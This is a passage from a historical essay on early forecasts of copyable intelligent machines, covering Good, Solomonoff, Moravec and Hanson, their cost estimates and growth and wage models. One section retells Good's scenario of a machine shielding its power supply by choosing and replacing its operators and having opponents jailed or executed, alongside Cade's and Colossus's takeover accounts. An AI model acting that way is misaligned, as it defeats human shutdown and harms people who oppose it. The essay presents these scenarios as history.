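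The price per neuron was for hardware, so a second machine of the same size would need another ten billion neurons and, unless they had become cheaper, another hundred billion dollars. Good also thought it might be useful to give many of the artificial neurons a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and the accuracy of the tuning would represent the strength of the connection. The machine would learn by improving the tuning of its filters. Everything it had learned would then be stored in the settings of an enormous number of physical components, and copying it would mean reading every setting and reproducing it in another machine. Good did not discuss whether this could be done.

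Good left open whether the machine would use radio, or even have a brain-like design. He thought it "just possible" that a machine made of reliable components could manage without so many of them working at once. Such a machine might look more like an ordinary computer, with a store that people could copy. But for the rest of the paper he assumed an artificial neural network, perhaps closely linked to an ordinary computer. He remarked that a large computer and a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval installation might as well be included, since they "would add little to the total cost".

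### Bowden's objection

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, a physicist who had helped to sell some of Britain's first computers, argued on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to construct human brains by the usual method. In the paper, Good took this as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He conceded that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that, if anyone could build one, a machine costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

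The concession is reasonable if every machine costs about as much as the first. A person who earns $10,000 a year for forty years earns $400,000 in all. At Good's figure of a hundred billion dollars, a machine that did only that person's work would cost as much as 250,000 such careers. Spending twice as much would make sense only if the better machine could do things that no number of ordinary people could.

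Suppose instead that the hundred billion dollars is a first-copy cost, and that each running copy needs $200,000 of hardware and energy over the same forty years. A million copies would cost $300,000 each on average, a quarter less than the people they replaced. Machines of ordinary ability would then be a good investment, and Bowden would be wrong even if ultraintelligence were impossible. Ray Solomonoff later supplied the premise for this reply when he stated that duplicates would be cheap. Good did not use the reply, although it would have met the objection directly.

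Good may have thought every machine would cost about as much as the first, but the passage is only weak evidence for this. He was answering a remark about building a single machine, and he may never have considered what a production run would cost. In 1959 he had expected very small, inexpensive electronic units within ten years. His concession also ignores speed. A machine of ordinary intelligence that worked a million times as fast as a person might do the work of a million people, which brings the hundred billion dollars down to $100,000 per person without any copying. Good expected computers to have roughly that advantage over the brain in the speed of their basic operations, but he did not use it against Bowden either. Perhaps he was granting Bowden's premise to reach the part of the argument that interested him.

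The exchange shows that Good put quality before numbers. Twice the cost of an ordinary machine would also pay for two ordinary machines, but he preferred one better machine because it could begin the explosion. He gave no calculation for the factor of two, and the estimate was evidently loose, since his 1962 essay had put the step from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton at only a small percentage.

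### Turning off the power

Other writers of the 1960s also imagined a machine so expensive that only a great power could build it. A writer named Cade, in a 1966 passage that lukeprog reprints, argued that an intelligent machine would require "a major national effort". Any nation that built one would want to use it fully and would let it decide national policy. Rival nations would have to do the same or submit, and Cade expected the process to end in "a single supreme central authority" over the Earth. Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, published the same year, describes two superpowers racing to build superintelligent computers, one of which takks control of the planet. In these accounts, the machine's expense is part of the danger because it concentrates power in whoever can pay.

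In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He called for an association to study the dangers. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation, which recalls his oracle under the United Nations.

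Many machines appear in the paper only after people have lost control. In an extract that lukeprog quotes, Good imagined that people might become redundant and eventually extinct while a "society of machines" carried on in a complex and interesting way. If the machines could not be conscious, no one would be left to find it interesting, and Good judged that such a world would have zero value. He still preferred it to societies where a few live in luxury and most in misery. He did not explain in that passage how the society would come to have so many machines.

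The takeover in the same paper involves one machine. Some people had suggested that its operators could switch off the power. Good answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. All these measures protect the power supply of one installation. A program that could run on other computers could survive a shutdown more easily, and seven years later Thomas Ryan imagined such a program, P-1.

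## Learning that passes from one machine to another: Moravec and Solomonoff, 1976–1998

I. J. Good estimated the cost of an ultraintelligent machine from the price of its parts, which implied that a second machine would cost about as much as the first. By the 1980s computing was so much cheaper that the hardware for a machine as capable as a person might become affordable while teaching it remained slow and expensive. A second machine would then cost much less than the first, provided that its owner could give it everything the first had learned.

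Ray Solomonoff stated this explicitly. He had attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College where artificial intelligence got its name, and in 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a method of prediction that gives the most weight to the shortest programs that produce the data. Grace Solomonoff (2026) recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that he worked for most of his life without academic or industrial support.

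Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, observed that training a very intelligent machine is expensive but that "the cost of training the next one is very small", because one machine can rapidly pass the information in its memory to another. Training is therefore part of the cost of the first copy, and each later copy requires only new hardware. He gave the point one sentence in a five-page article and immediately added that cost was not the most important thing about such machines, since they could also do things that no group of people could. But his forecast of how soon machines would match the world's computer scientists depends on this observation.

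### From one machine to ten thousand

The article divides the progress of AI into milestones, beginning with the Dartmouth meeting as Milestone A. B would be a general theory of problem solving, C a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and D a machine that could read almost any English text and absorb most of it. The last three compare machines with people:

- Milestone E is a machine with a general problem-solving ability near that of a person, in the fields it was designed for, presumably mathematics, science and industry.
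- Milestone F is a machine with a capacity near that of the whole computer science community.
- Milestone G is a machine with a capacity many times that of the community.

Solomonoff thought that B was the bottleneck. He estimated that it might take one to fifty years, more probably two to twenty-five. He complained that the commercial success of expert systems (programs built from the knowledge of human specialists) was drawing bright students away from theory. He thought C and D might follow five or ten years after B, and E only a few years after that.

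Solomonoff based the step from E to F on a count of researchers. He estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science, so ten thousand machines of human ability would be about as capable as all of them. He expected that constructing ten thousand "duplicates" of the original machine would take not much more than ten years. The number is a rounded-up measure of research capacity, and he did not present it as a forecast of how many AIs would exist.

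Copying the memory is quick, so the ten years must be for the hardware. Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain would cost about $10 million in 1985, and he assumed that the price would halve every four years. Five halvings would bring it to about $310,000 in 2005, which agrees with his own figure of several hundred thousand dollars for that year. Ten thousand machines bought all at once would then cost $3.1 billion. Because prices would keep falling, a buyer who spent $116 million a year from 2005 could get the same number in ten years. Solomonoff gave no such budget, and he also expected the first artificial computer scientists to help speed up construction.

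The ten-year gap therefore depends on how much people will spend and when the first machine arrives. If the general theory took longer and Milestone E came in 2025, there would be a hardware overhang, because ten thousand machines would cost only about $100 million and a rich owner could start them almost immediately.

### How the community becomes infinite

From Milestone F onwards, the machines speed up the research that makes more machines affordable. Solomonoff described this with two equations:

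dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

- t is the time in years.
- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. It is 1 at the start, when all of it is human.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start.
- R is the rate of spending on machines. At R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.
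- A is the rate at which a community of size 1 makes computing cheaper. To double x every four years, A must be (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173 per year.

In the first equation, the community grows each year by the computing power that year's money buys. In the second, the rate of progress in computing is proportional to the number of researchers, so once machines have doubled the community, the price of computing halves every two years instead of every four.

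The two equations combine into one. The second can be written dx/dt = A × c × x, and dividing the first by it gives

dc/dx = R / (A × c).

Multiplying by c and integrating from the start, where c and x are both 1, gives

(c² − 1)/2 = (R/A) × (x − 1).

This gives R × x in terms of c, and R × x is the growth rate of the community, so

dc/dt = R + A × (c² − 1)/2.

Once c is large, the community grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. At R = 0.1 the community first doubles in 5.3 years, then in 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7. The doubling times add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. A quantity that grows in proportion to its size, such as money at compound interest, takes the same time for every doubling and never becomes infinite.

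That time T is the integral of 1/(R + A × (c² − 1)/2) from c = 1 to infinity. Direct integration gives slightly shorter times than the article does:

| R | T given by Solomonoff, in years | T by direct integration, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

The small differences do not affect his argument. The weak effect of spending is more striking, since a hundredth of the money makes the wait less than five times as long.

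Solomonoff then put dates to the model. Ten thousand machines at $10 million each would cost $100 billion in 1985. The price of computing would halve ten times in about forty years, a thousandfold drop, so the same machines would cost $100 million in 2025, where he started the equations. Spending $10 million a year then gives R = 0.1, and c reaches infinity about eleven years later, in 2036. He conceded that infinity was "a bit high" but thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, which would be Milestone G. In the exact solution, c reaches 100 only six weeks before it reaches infinity.

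### What the result depends on

The total bill for this hundredfold scientific community is about $110 million, which is hard to believe. Several assumptions make it so low.

The first equation has no term for teaching. Hardware counts as computer scientists as soon as it is bought, which is reasonable only if each new machine can receive the memory of an old one. If every machine instead needed its own $1 million education, a budget of $10 million a year would educate at most ten machines a year, however cheap the hardware became, and reaching ten thousand would take at least a thousand years. The community would grow at most linearly, so its size would not become infinite in a finite time. Solomonoff's model therefore depends on the transfer of memory, which he mentions in a single sentence.

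Cheap copying is not enough, however. If computing stayed at its starting price, $10 million a year would bring c to only 2.1 after eleven years. If the price halved every four years regardless of the number of researchers, c would reach 4.3 in the same time and would need about thirty years to reach 100. The rest of the growth comes from the second equation, in which computing gets cheaper faster as the number of researchers grows. This differs from Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine had to design a cleverer one, because here the machines need only become cheaper and more numerous.

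The second equation assumes that industry can cut the price of computing ever faster. By the time c reaches 100, a dollar has to buy about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start. That requires thirteen halvings of the price, which would take 52 years at the old rate but take less than eleven in the model. By then the price is halving every two weeks, so researchers would have to design each new generation of computers, and factories would have to build and deliver it, in that time.

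The model also assumes that each halving of the cost of computing is as easy as the last, and its prediction that the research community becomes infinite depends mainly on this. If the halvings started at the same pace but each took twice as much research as the one before, the community would grow exponentially, to a little under four times its original size after eleven years, and would never become infinite. If instead researchers got in one another's way, so that doubling their number sped up progress by much less than a factor of two, the community would still become infinite, but later.

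Solomonoff knew that this was the weak point. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down, and he identified the continued fall in computing costs as critical. Costs had kept falling only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He thought the technologies then in sight could sustain the fall for several more orders of magnitude, but he admitted that there was only faith based on past performance beyond that.

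### A century of inventions in a year

Solomonoff worried about the pace of invention in the hundredfold community. He listed advances of the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers, and asked his readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. People had managed nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it.

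He hoped that the machines would help by explaining each new technology in terms that people understood, and he thought people would be foolish to use one that nobody could explain to them. The machines could also predict the results of social policies, but a public prediction can make itself false by changing what people do, and someone who wants a particular answer can feed the machine selected data.

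In his 1985 article, Ray Solomonoff used cheap copying to argue that technology would change very fast. He did not suggest that the copies themselves could be dangerous, for example by acting together against their owners, copying themselves without permission or falling into the wrong hands. Yet Grace Solomonoff reports that as a student in Chicago he had called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, the usual name at the time for the study of thinking machines, and that nobody responded.

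### Two experts in one head

In a short list of afterthoughts, Solomonoff gave two corrections to his hardware estimates, which he expected to partly cancel out. The hardware for one brain might cost three to ten times as much as he had estimated, which at his assumed rate of progress would delay everything by six to thirteen years. But matching the community of computer scientists might take less hardware than ten thousand brains, by at least the same factor and probably much more.

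His reason was that productivity depends on communication, and he introduced it with a saying that it is better to have "two experts in the same head" than two in the same room. Two scientists who work independently produce about twice as much as one. If they communicate well they produce far more, even though they have only words and little access to each other's unspoken ideas. The parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail and at high speed. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive.

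If he was right, an owner with enough hardware for ten thousand duplicates would do better to build one enormous machine. The article describes two possible futures, a population of copies and a single enormous machine, and its author seems to have leaned towards the second, as Good had in 1962.

Solomonoff did not discuss how the two plans differ in risk. Copying is the safer investment, even if the single large machine would do better science, because a duplicate can use the original's memory as it stands and its owner knows in advance what it can do. A machine ten thousand times as large is a new design, and somebody has to work out how its parts should cooperate and perhaps train it again.

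### Moravec's cheap machines and copied minds

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, had predicted large numbers of intelligent machines several years earlier, but for a different reason. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay first dated July 1976, Moravec (1978) estimated that a human brain does about a million times as much computing as the standard machine in AI laboratories. A million small computers might match it, at $1,000 each or $1 billion in total. He expected the total price to fall to $1 million within ten years, and to that of a pocket calculator fifteen years later.

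Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, did the calculation again with supercomputers. One artificial person would need ten thousand of them at $10 million each, for a total cost of $100 billion, which he called "an offer easily refused". Seven years later, Solomonoff thought the same sum would buy ten thousand artificial people. Moravec expected computing to become ten times cheaper every five years, which accounts for a factor of about 25 of the difference. The remaining factor of 400 comes from different choices of computer and different guesses about the brain. Any prediction of how many copies could be run on a given budget was subject to errors of that size.

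Both of Moravec's essays argue that even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in competition with them. Machines would cost less to produce and maintain, "so more of them can be put to work with given resources". In *The Endless Frontier* he added that progress would speed up as "multitudes of cheap machines" went to work as programmers and engineers, improving the hardware and software they were made of. Solomonoff's equations describe the same feedback. But Moravec expected multitudes of machines because they would be cheap to produce. When he wrote about machines as workers, he did not say that they would be expensive to teach or that one could receive another's training.

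He also imagined machines that multiplied physically. Robot factories in the asteroids would mine raw materials and turn them into more robots and more factories. Their numbers would grow exponentially as long as they reproduced faster than they wore out. As in Butler's economy of machines, reproduction would take a whole industry, but this industry would no longer include people.

The same essays also cover copying a mind, but in passages about personal survival. Moravec describes an operation in which a robot surgeon examines about a hundred of a patient's neurons, writes a program that imitates them, connects it in their place and removes the originals. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer. Later writers call such a mind an upload. Moravec points out that the program could be copied into similar machines to make two, or a thousand,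 thinking, feeling versions of the patient.

Moravec suggested several uses for such copies. A recording on magnetic tape would protect a person against fatal accidents. A copy sent by radio could visit the moon and return with its memories. Two versions of a person who had led separate lives might merge their memories. Two different people might do the same and pick up each other's skills. Moravec thought such merging would gradually wear away individuality and end in a "community mind".

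In the last proposal, learning already passes directly from one mind to another, seven years before Solomonoff's article. This is technically harder than what Solomonoff proposed, because merging part of one memory into another requires understanding how both are organised, while duplicating a whole memory does not. Moravec did not connect the proposal with his cheap workers, and he never suggested that someone might make a thousand copies of one skilled programmer and put them all to work.

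### Robots that leave the factory educated

Moravec later used the idea of copying inconsistently. An extract reprinted by lukeprog shows that his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, repeats the argument about competition in nearly the same words. Moravec asks why anyone would rush into an age of intelligent machines, and answers that a culture has very little choice if it is to remain viable. He argues that a plague, an asteroid or some other disaster will come sooner or later, and that a bigger, more diverse and more competent culture can deal with it better.

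In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described robots that would learn from experience. Their programs would offer several ways of doing each step of a task, each with a number for how desirable it was. A "pain" signal would lower the numbers of recent choices and a "pleasure" signal would raise them, so a robot that kept banging its elbow while chopping beef would learn to use its other hand. Moravec expected this training to be very tedious, so he proposed a later generation of robots that could rehearse tasks in simulation.

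The essay does not mention another obvious remedy, which would be to train one robot and copy its numbers into the rest, at least for anything that did not depend on a particular kitchen. In its version of the brain operation, the patient moves into a computer and thinks ten thousand times faster, but makes no copies. Moravec left copying out even though he had described copied minds thirteen years earlier and certainly had not forgotten them.

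In a paper about computing power, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) made the general observation that animals learn individually, while what one robot learns can be copied to another. He gave the example of commercial programs that recognised text or speech. Developers had trained them for months or years, but each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Moravec's university demonstrated in 1992, had learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers.

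Solomonoff had inferred that once one machine was trained, others would be cheap to train because its memory could be transferred to them. Moravec added that the computer used for training could differ from the one that did the work. Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, could process the training data under human supervision. The manufacturer would then condense the results into efficient programs and settings and copy them into "myriads" of robots with modest processors. Present-day AI is arranged in much the same way. Epoch AI's figures for training and running a leading model imply a ratio of roughly the same size, although Moravec's thousand was only a guess.

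### One artificial human for twenty million dollars

In the same paper, Moravec explained why nobody was yet trying to build a human-level machine. He compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that matching it would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS. The best supercomputers of 1998 reached a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec asked why anyone would tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar machine to develop one "ersatz-human" when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. Scientists needed those computers for physical simulations that cheaper machines couldn't run.

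This is almost Bowden's objection of 1962, and transferable training does not overcome it at 1998 prices. Somebody who earned $50,000 a year for forty years would earn $2 million. Each running copy would need its own $20 million computer, so even with free training it would cost ten times that. By Moravec's estimate, the computer would still fall well short of a brain.

He concluded that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. He did not derive this threshold, and it is strict, because a machine that could do a whole job would pay for itself even at the price of a year's salary. In 1978 he had used that price for what human-equivalent machines might cost within twenty years. He reported in 1998 that computer performance was doubling every year, and at that rate the price would fall from a salary of $50,000 to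 $1,000 in less than six years.

His objection also assumes that the first machine would do only what one ordinary person can. Solomonoff wanted the early machines to work on computer science, because their discoveries would make all later machines cheaper. An investor might accept a loss on the first machine if they expected this, or if they expected to sell the trained program once computers were cheaper. Moravec reasoned the same way about his factory computers, since no single robot would justify the price of a supercomputer but many together might. He did not extend this reasoning to human-level minds, perhaps because he thought any such program would need 100 million MIPS wherever it ran.

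### A gap in the timeline

It is hard to tell how much these texts influenced later writing on AI risk. The timeline of early ideas that Luke Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog in 2012 runs to 1993 and has no entry for the cheap copying of intelligent machines. It includes von Neumann's self-reproducing automata and the self-spreading program in Ryan's novel, but nothing about an owner duplicating a trained machine. Solomonoff is not in the entries or the references. *Mind Children* is included for its argument that people may need to develop AI quickly to survive other dangers. The quotation has an ellipsis where the 1978 essay has its sentence about putting more machines to work.

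Muehlhauser knew of Solomonoff's article, since Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list it among earlier discussions of how likely an intelligence explosion is and what would follow from one. Its absence from the timeline probably reflects how he chose the entries. He called the timeline incomplete and limited it to significant new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, leaving out works that only tried to predict when AI would arrive. Solomonoff's article consists mostly of predicted dates and describes no catastrophe.

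The gap suggests that in 2012 a well-read historian of the subject did not see easy copying as a separate argument about AI's dangers that had an early source. It does not show that the idea was unknown before 1993, since Solomonoff had published it, or that nobody had picked it up from him. A bare citation of his article is equally weak evidence that someone had, because it does not show which of the article's ideas the reader took from it.

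Readers who did single out the article have mostly valued it as an early model of the technological singularity, a common name for the point at which machine-driven progress runs away, rather than for the idea that machines can pass on their training. *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI* (Hall, 2013), a reply published in a volume in Solomonoff's honour, calls the equations arguably the first formal mathematical model of the singularity. Grace Solomonoff likewise describes his "Infinity Point" as an early version of the singularity that Ray Kurzweil later made popular. Hall's abstract mentions machines that "can be produced with exponentially decreasing costs" but not the transfer of training from one to the next.

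## Copied human minds and the price of labour: Hanson, 1994–2001

Robin Hanson wrote about copied minds as workers, which Moravec had never done. Hanson had gone back to university after nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Over Christmas 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate school, he applied economics, his new subject, to copied minds. He published the result in the magazine *Extropy* as *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and thanked Moravec, among others, for comments on earlier drafts.

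Hanson assumed that designing an intelligent program from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks ever. If so, computers might match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program one to think. Uploading would avoid this problem, because researchers would need to understand only how small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, respond to one another. They could then reproduce one person's brain unit by unit on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of machine, which programmers can do without understanding the program, as long as they know the language it is written in. The upload could do whatever the person could do, including their job.

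### A trade filled by one lawyer

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, so she asks only whether the copy's life would be worth living. The copy would own nothing, but it would have all her training and could earn a lawyer's wages at once. She agrees if those wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, nobody else has to pay for the copy, because it can borrow the price of its own brain and body and still be glad to exist while it repays the loan.

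The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Wages for contract lawyers fall as copies enter the trade, and she keeps agreeing to more copies until wages reach her minimum. Most uploads might refuse such offers, but a few who accept can fill the whole trade. Unless they are few enough to conspire to keep wages up, the wage ends up near the lowest that any capable upload will accept. There are more contract lawyers than before, but many of the old ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of the same woman.

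The process selects for character as well as skill. Investors would look for capable people who would accept low pay and "value life even when life is hard", since copies of such people would be the most likely to repay their loans. Uploads who disliked being copied would become a small part of the population. Those who copied themselves just for pleasure would multiply for a while and then run short of money. Hanson expected the survivors to spend on copies, training or leisure only what brought the best long-term return.

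Hanson did not estimate the price of the first upload, but he argued that if turning a brain into an upload cost far more than copying an existing upload, investors would rather copy a proven worker than pay for a new scan. "Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might then do almost every job. In this argument, a high first-copy cost reduces how many different people are copied without limiting the total number of copies.

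Hanson also saw that delay could make the change more abrupt. If politicians delayed uploading while computers kept getting cheaper, the first uploads could run very fast or in great numbers on the hardware available by then. This is a hardware overhang, though he did not use the term. Other things would slow the change. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. People also learn most jobs by working beside others, and a fast upload with ordinary colleagues could not speed that up.

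In *The Age of Em*, a book about a world of brain emulations or "ems", Hanson (2016) argued that this competition requires few people. He expected almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of renting the hardware once a thousand people had been scanned and programmers had found a thousand useful adjustments to the resulting minds. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson added that talent would stop earning a premium. A gifted lawyer earns more than a janitor partly because gifted lawyers are scarce. If an employer can copy either at the same cost, the lawyer's extra pay need only cover her training, and employers will hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

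### When a copy becomes cheaper than a worker

Suppose that a person earns $50,000 a year and that a copy able to do the same job costs $1.6 million a year to run, including the rent of its hardware. If running costs halve every two years, the cost after t years is

c(t) = c₀ × 2^(−t/2),

and it equals the wage w when

t = 2 × log₂(c₀ / w).

Here c₀ / w is 32, or 2^5, so the copy breaks even after ten years. Before then, running one for this job makes no sense, however many stored copies exist.

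A year later the running cost is about $35,000, so each copy working at the old wage brings in almost $15,000 a year more than it costs. Anyone with a stored copy and a loan can profit by starting another. The new worker needs no childhood or schooling and can start as soon as its computer is ready. If factories can deliver hardware for 100,000 copies that year, the workforce can grow by 100,000, and the profits will help pay for more factories. Supply grows as fast as people can build hardware, until the wage has fallen to $35,000 and further copies would bring no profit. After that the wage falls with the running cost, reaching about $1,600 in the twentieth year.

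Human populations do not respond to high wages like this. Hanson mentioned the Hutterites, an American religious group that had averaged nine children per family for a century. If all nine children survive and have families of their own, the population multiplies by four and a half each generation. With generations of 25 years, it doubles about every twelve years.

A wage equal to the running cost leaves nothing to repay the first-copy cost. Hanson thought uploads would deal with this as software companies do, by charging more than an additional copy costs, and that a family of copies might keep the price up by deciding centrally how many to make. The margin could be very small. If scanning and training one excellent worker cost $1 billion, a million copies would repay it in ten years, ignoring interest, at $100 per copy per year.

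### A model with machines on both sides

In September 1998 Hanson told a mailing list that he had "finally" done a formal analysis, and his announcement, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), promised both much faster growth and falling wages. The finished paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which later economists date to 2001, covers uploads and designed AI alike. Its purpose was to reconcile two facts that seem to conflict: machines had so far mostly raised wages, yet a machine that could do everything a worker does ought to lower them. In the simplest version, the economy's output is

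Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, with L = H + U.

- A is the general level of technology.
- H is human labour, and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it.
- M is ordinary computers.
- K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and education.
- α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to each input. They add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

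Ordinary computers complement human work because they multiply the contribution of labour, so more of them make each worker more valuable. Intelligent machines are substitutes for human workers because they simply add to the supply of labour. Both kinds of machine have the same price per unit, P, which keeps falling.

Competition sets the wage at what one more worker would add to output, which is αY/L. Without intelligent machines, L is the number of people, and the wage rises with output per person. Investors buy an intelligent machine only if it earns at least as much as the same money would elsewhere. If the interest rate is I and computer prices fall at a rate d, a machine bought at price P has to earn P × (I + d) a year, because its owner must recover both the interest and the loss in its value. If prices halve every two years, d is about 0.35. At 5 per cent interest, a machine that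 does a $50,000 job is then worth buying at about $126,000, compared with $1 million if prices were steady. The figure is lower when prices are falling because a buyer who expects a cheaper machine next year has reason to wait.

Eventually the rising wage meets the falling price of intelligent machines. Investors then buy machines until the wage falls to P × (I + d), which determines the size of the machine "population". If interest rates are steady, the wage then falls at the same rate as the price of computers.

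Hanson solved the model for steady growth. If technology improves at a rate a and the human population grows at a rate n, output grows at

(a + α×n + γ×d) / (1 − β − γ)

before intelligent machines and at

(a + (α + γ)×d) / (1 − β − α − γ)

afterwards. The cheapening of computers, which used to act only through the small exponent γ, now acts through labour's exponent as well. Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology improving by 1 per cent a year, the population growing by 1.5 per cent and computer prices halving every two years.

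| Case | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| Before intelligent machines | 4.3% | 16 years |
| After | 45% | 18 months |
| After, if people keep some jobs | 31% | 27 months |
| Before, if computer prices never fell | 2.9% | 24 years |
| After, if computer prices never fell | 4.3% | 16 years |

The doubling times in the first three rows are Hanson's. The last two rows apply his formulas to a case he did not discuss, and they show that being able to add workers at will does little by itself to speed up growth. Growth rises tenfold because those workers run on hardware that is rapidly getting cheaper, much as in Solomonoff's equations.

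By Hanson's main figures, the number of workers, nearly all of them machines, grows at about 80 per cent a year, doubling every ten and a half months. Output doubles only every eighteen months, so output per worker halves every two years. But Hanson assumes that factories can produce any amount of hardware instantly and that it never wears out. His model therefore gives the number of machines that investors would want, but does not account for the time factories would need to make them.

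Hanson considered the estimate conservative. When he raised all three exponents by a fifth, and slowed technical progress to keep the starting growth rate about the same, the doubling time fell to under six months. He also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. In that version, shifting less than one twenty-fifth of labour's share to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and shifting slightly more left the model with no steady growth rate. Such sensitivity is as much a reason to distrust these models as to expect explosive growth, and Hanson based his conclusions on the less extreme version.

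In the simplest model, machines also become able to do every job at the same moment. In a second version, computers take over jobs one by one, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Every job done well makes the others more valuable, so automation raises the wages of people in the jobs that remain. When few remain, wages fall almost as fast as computer prices, unless people's advantage in the last jobs is enormous. Machines would still go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in only four years if computer prices halved every two years, output per person grew by 22 per cent a year, and people's advantage were three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th.

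### Will uploads come, and will people still want people?

Nobody can be sure that uploading is possible. Hanson argued in 1994 that a good enough model of each small unit of the brain should exist, because ordinary physics is local and finite and brain states survive small disturbances. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that the brain depends on quantum gravity, which Hanson thought extremely unlikely. Hanson's argument is a good reason to think that such a model exists, but it gives little reason to think that anyone will find it or be able to read billions of cells accurately enough to use it.

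The wage argument, however, requires only a worker that an owner can copy. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson still expected emulations to arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability, but the growth model doesn't depend on that forecast, because U may be any intelligent machine. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar case about artificial general intelligence rather than uploads. It says technical progress might keep wages up for a time, but predicts that scarce land and energy will eventually bring them down.

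A more promising possibility for workers is that customers may want some services only from people, perhaps because being served by a human confers status. In Hanson's model, if labour that only people can supply keeps an exponent of 0.05 instead of dropping to zero, growth slows to the 27-month doubling in the table and human wages rise with output again. Wages start low because people's share of output has fallen by four fifths, but at that growth rate they would make up the loss in about five and a half years. This recovery depends on customers continuing to spend a steady fraction of their fast-growing income on human work, and Hanson offered no evidence on whether they would.

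Caplan's main objection was to the speed of growth. *The Age of Em* shortened the economy's doubling time from 18 months in the earlier model to one month. Hanson based this partly on past jumps in economic growth and partly on 3D printers that could make about half of their own parts in three days. Reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), Caplan answered that zoning rules, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow growth, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. He is right about the printers, since they do not print processors, the most important part of an em. But slower growth would not undermine Hanson's account of wages, because wages depend on what a copy costs and not on how fast the economy grows.

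### Could the law keep wages up?

Hanson expected many voters to want uploading banned. In a 1994 essay, he argued that without a world government some country would develop it anyway, and that taxing uploads and compensating the losers would be better than a ban. The sociologist and bioethicist James Hughes attacked the essay in a 2004 book for its "dismal, elitist utopia", and the two men debated it by email in 2006. Hughes wanted minimum wages, limits on working hours and, if necessary, limits on copying. Hanson replied that any law that raised upload wages far above the cost of making uploads would do so by preventing most of them from existing.

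Hanson also doubted that anyone could enforce a legal minimum wage for uploads. In Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, he imagines that an upload costs $1 a year to run and that the legal wage is $100 a year. An upload who wants to start a business with 10,000 employees would have to pay $1 million a year to hire them lawfully. Making 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus the expense of hiding the computers, and his copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload efficiently. Hughes answered that people evade today's labour laws too, and that better surveillance would make enforcement cheaper. Both agreed that enforcement would require some form of global governance.

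The example assumes that 10,000 uploads fit on machines that one man can hide. If each upload needed a large installation with its own power supply, inspectors could find them much as they find factories. A wage law would therefore be more likely to work in the early years, when uploads are expensive to run, than later.

Theft would be another problem for the law. Hanson warned that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might make millions more and force them to work as slaves in secret, so uploads might refuse to travel as data without strong encryption.

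### Owners and workers

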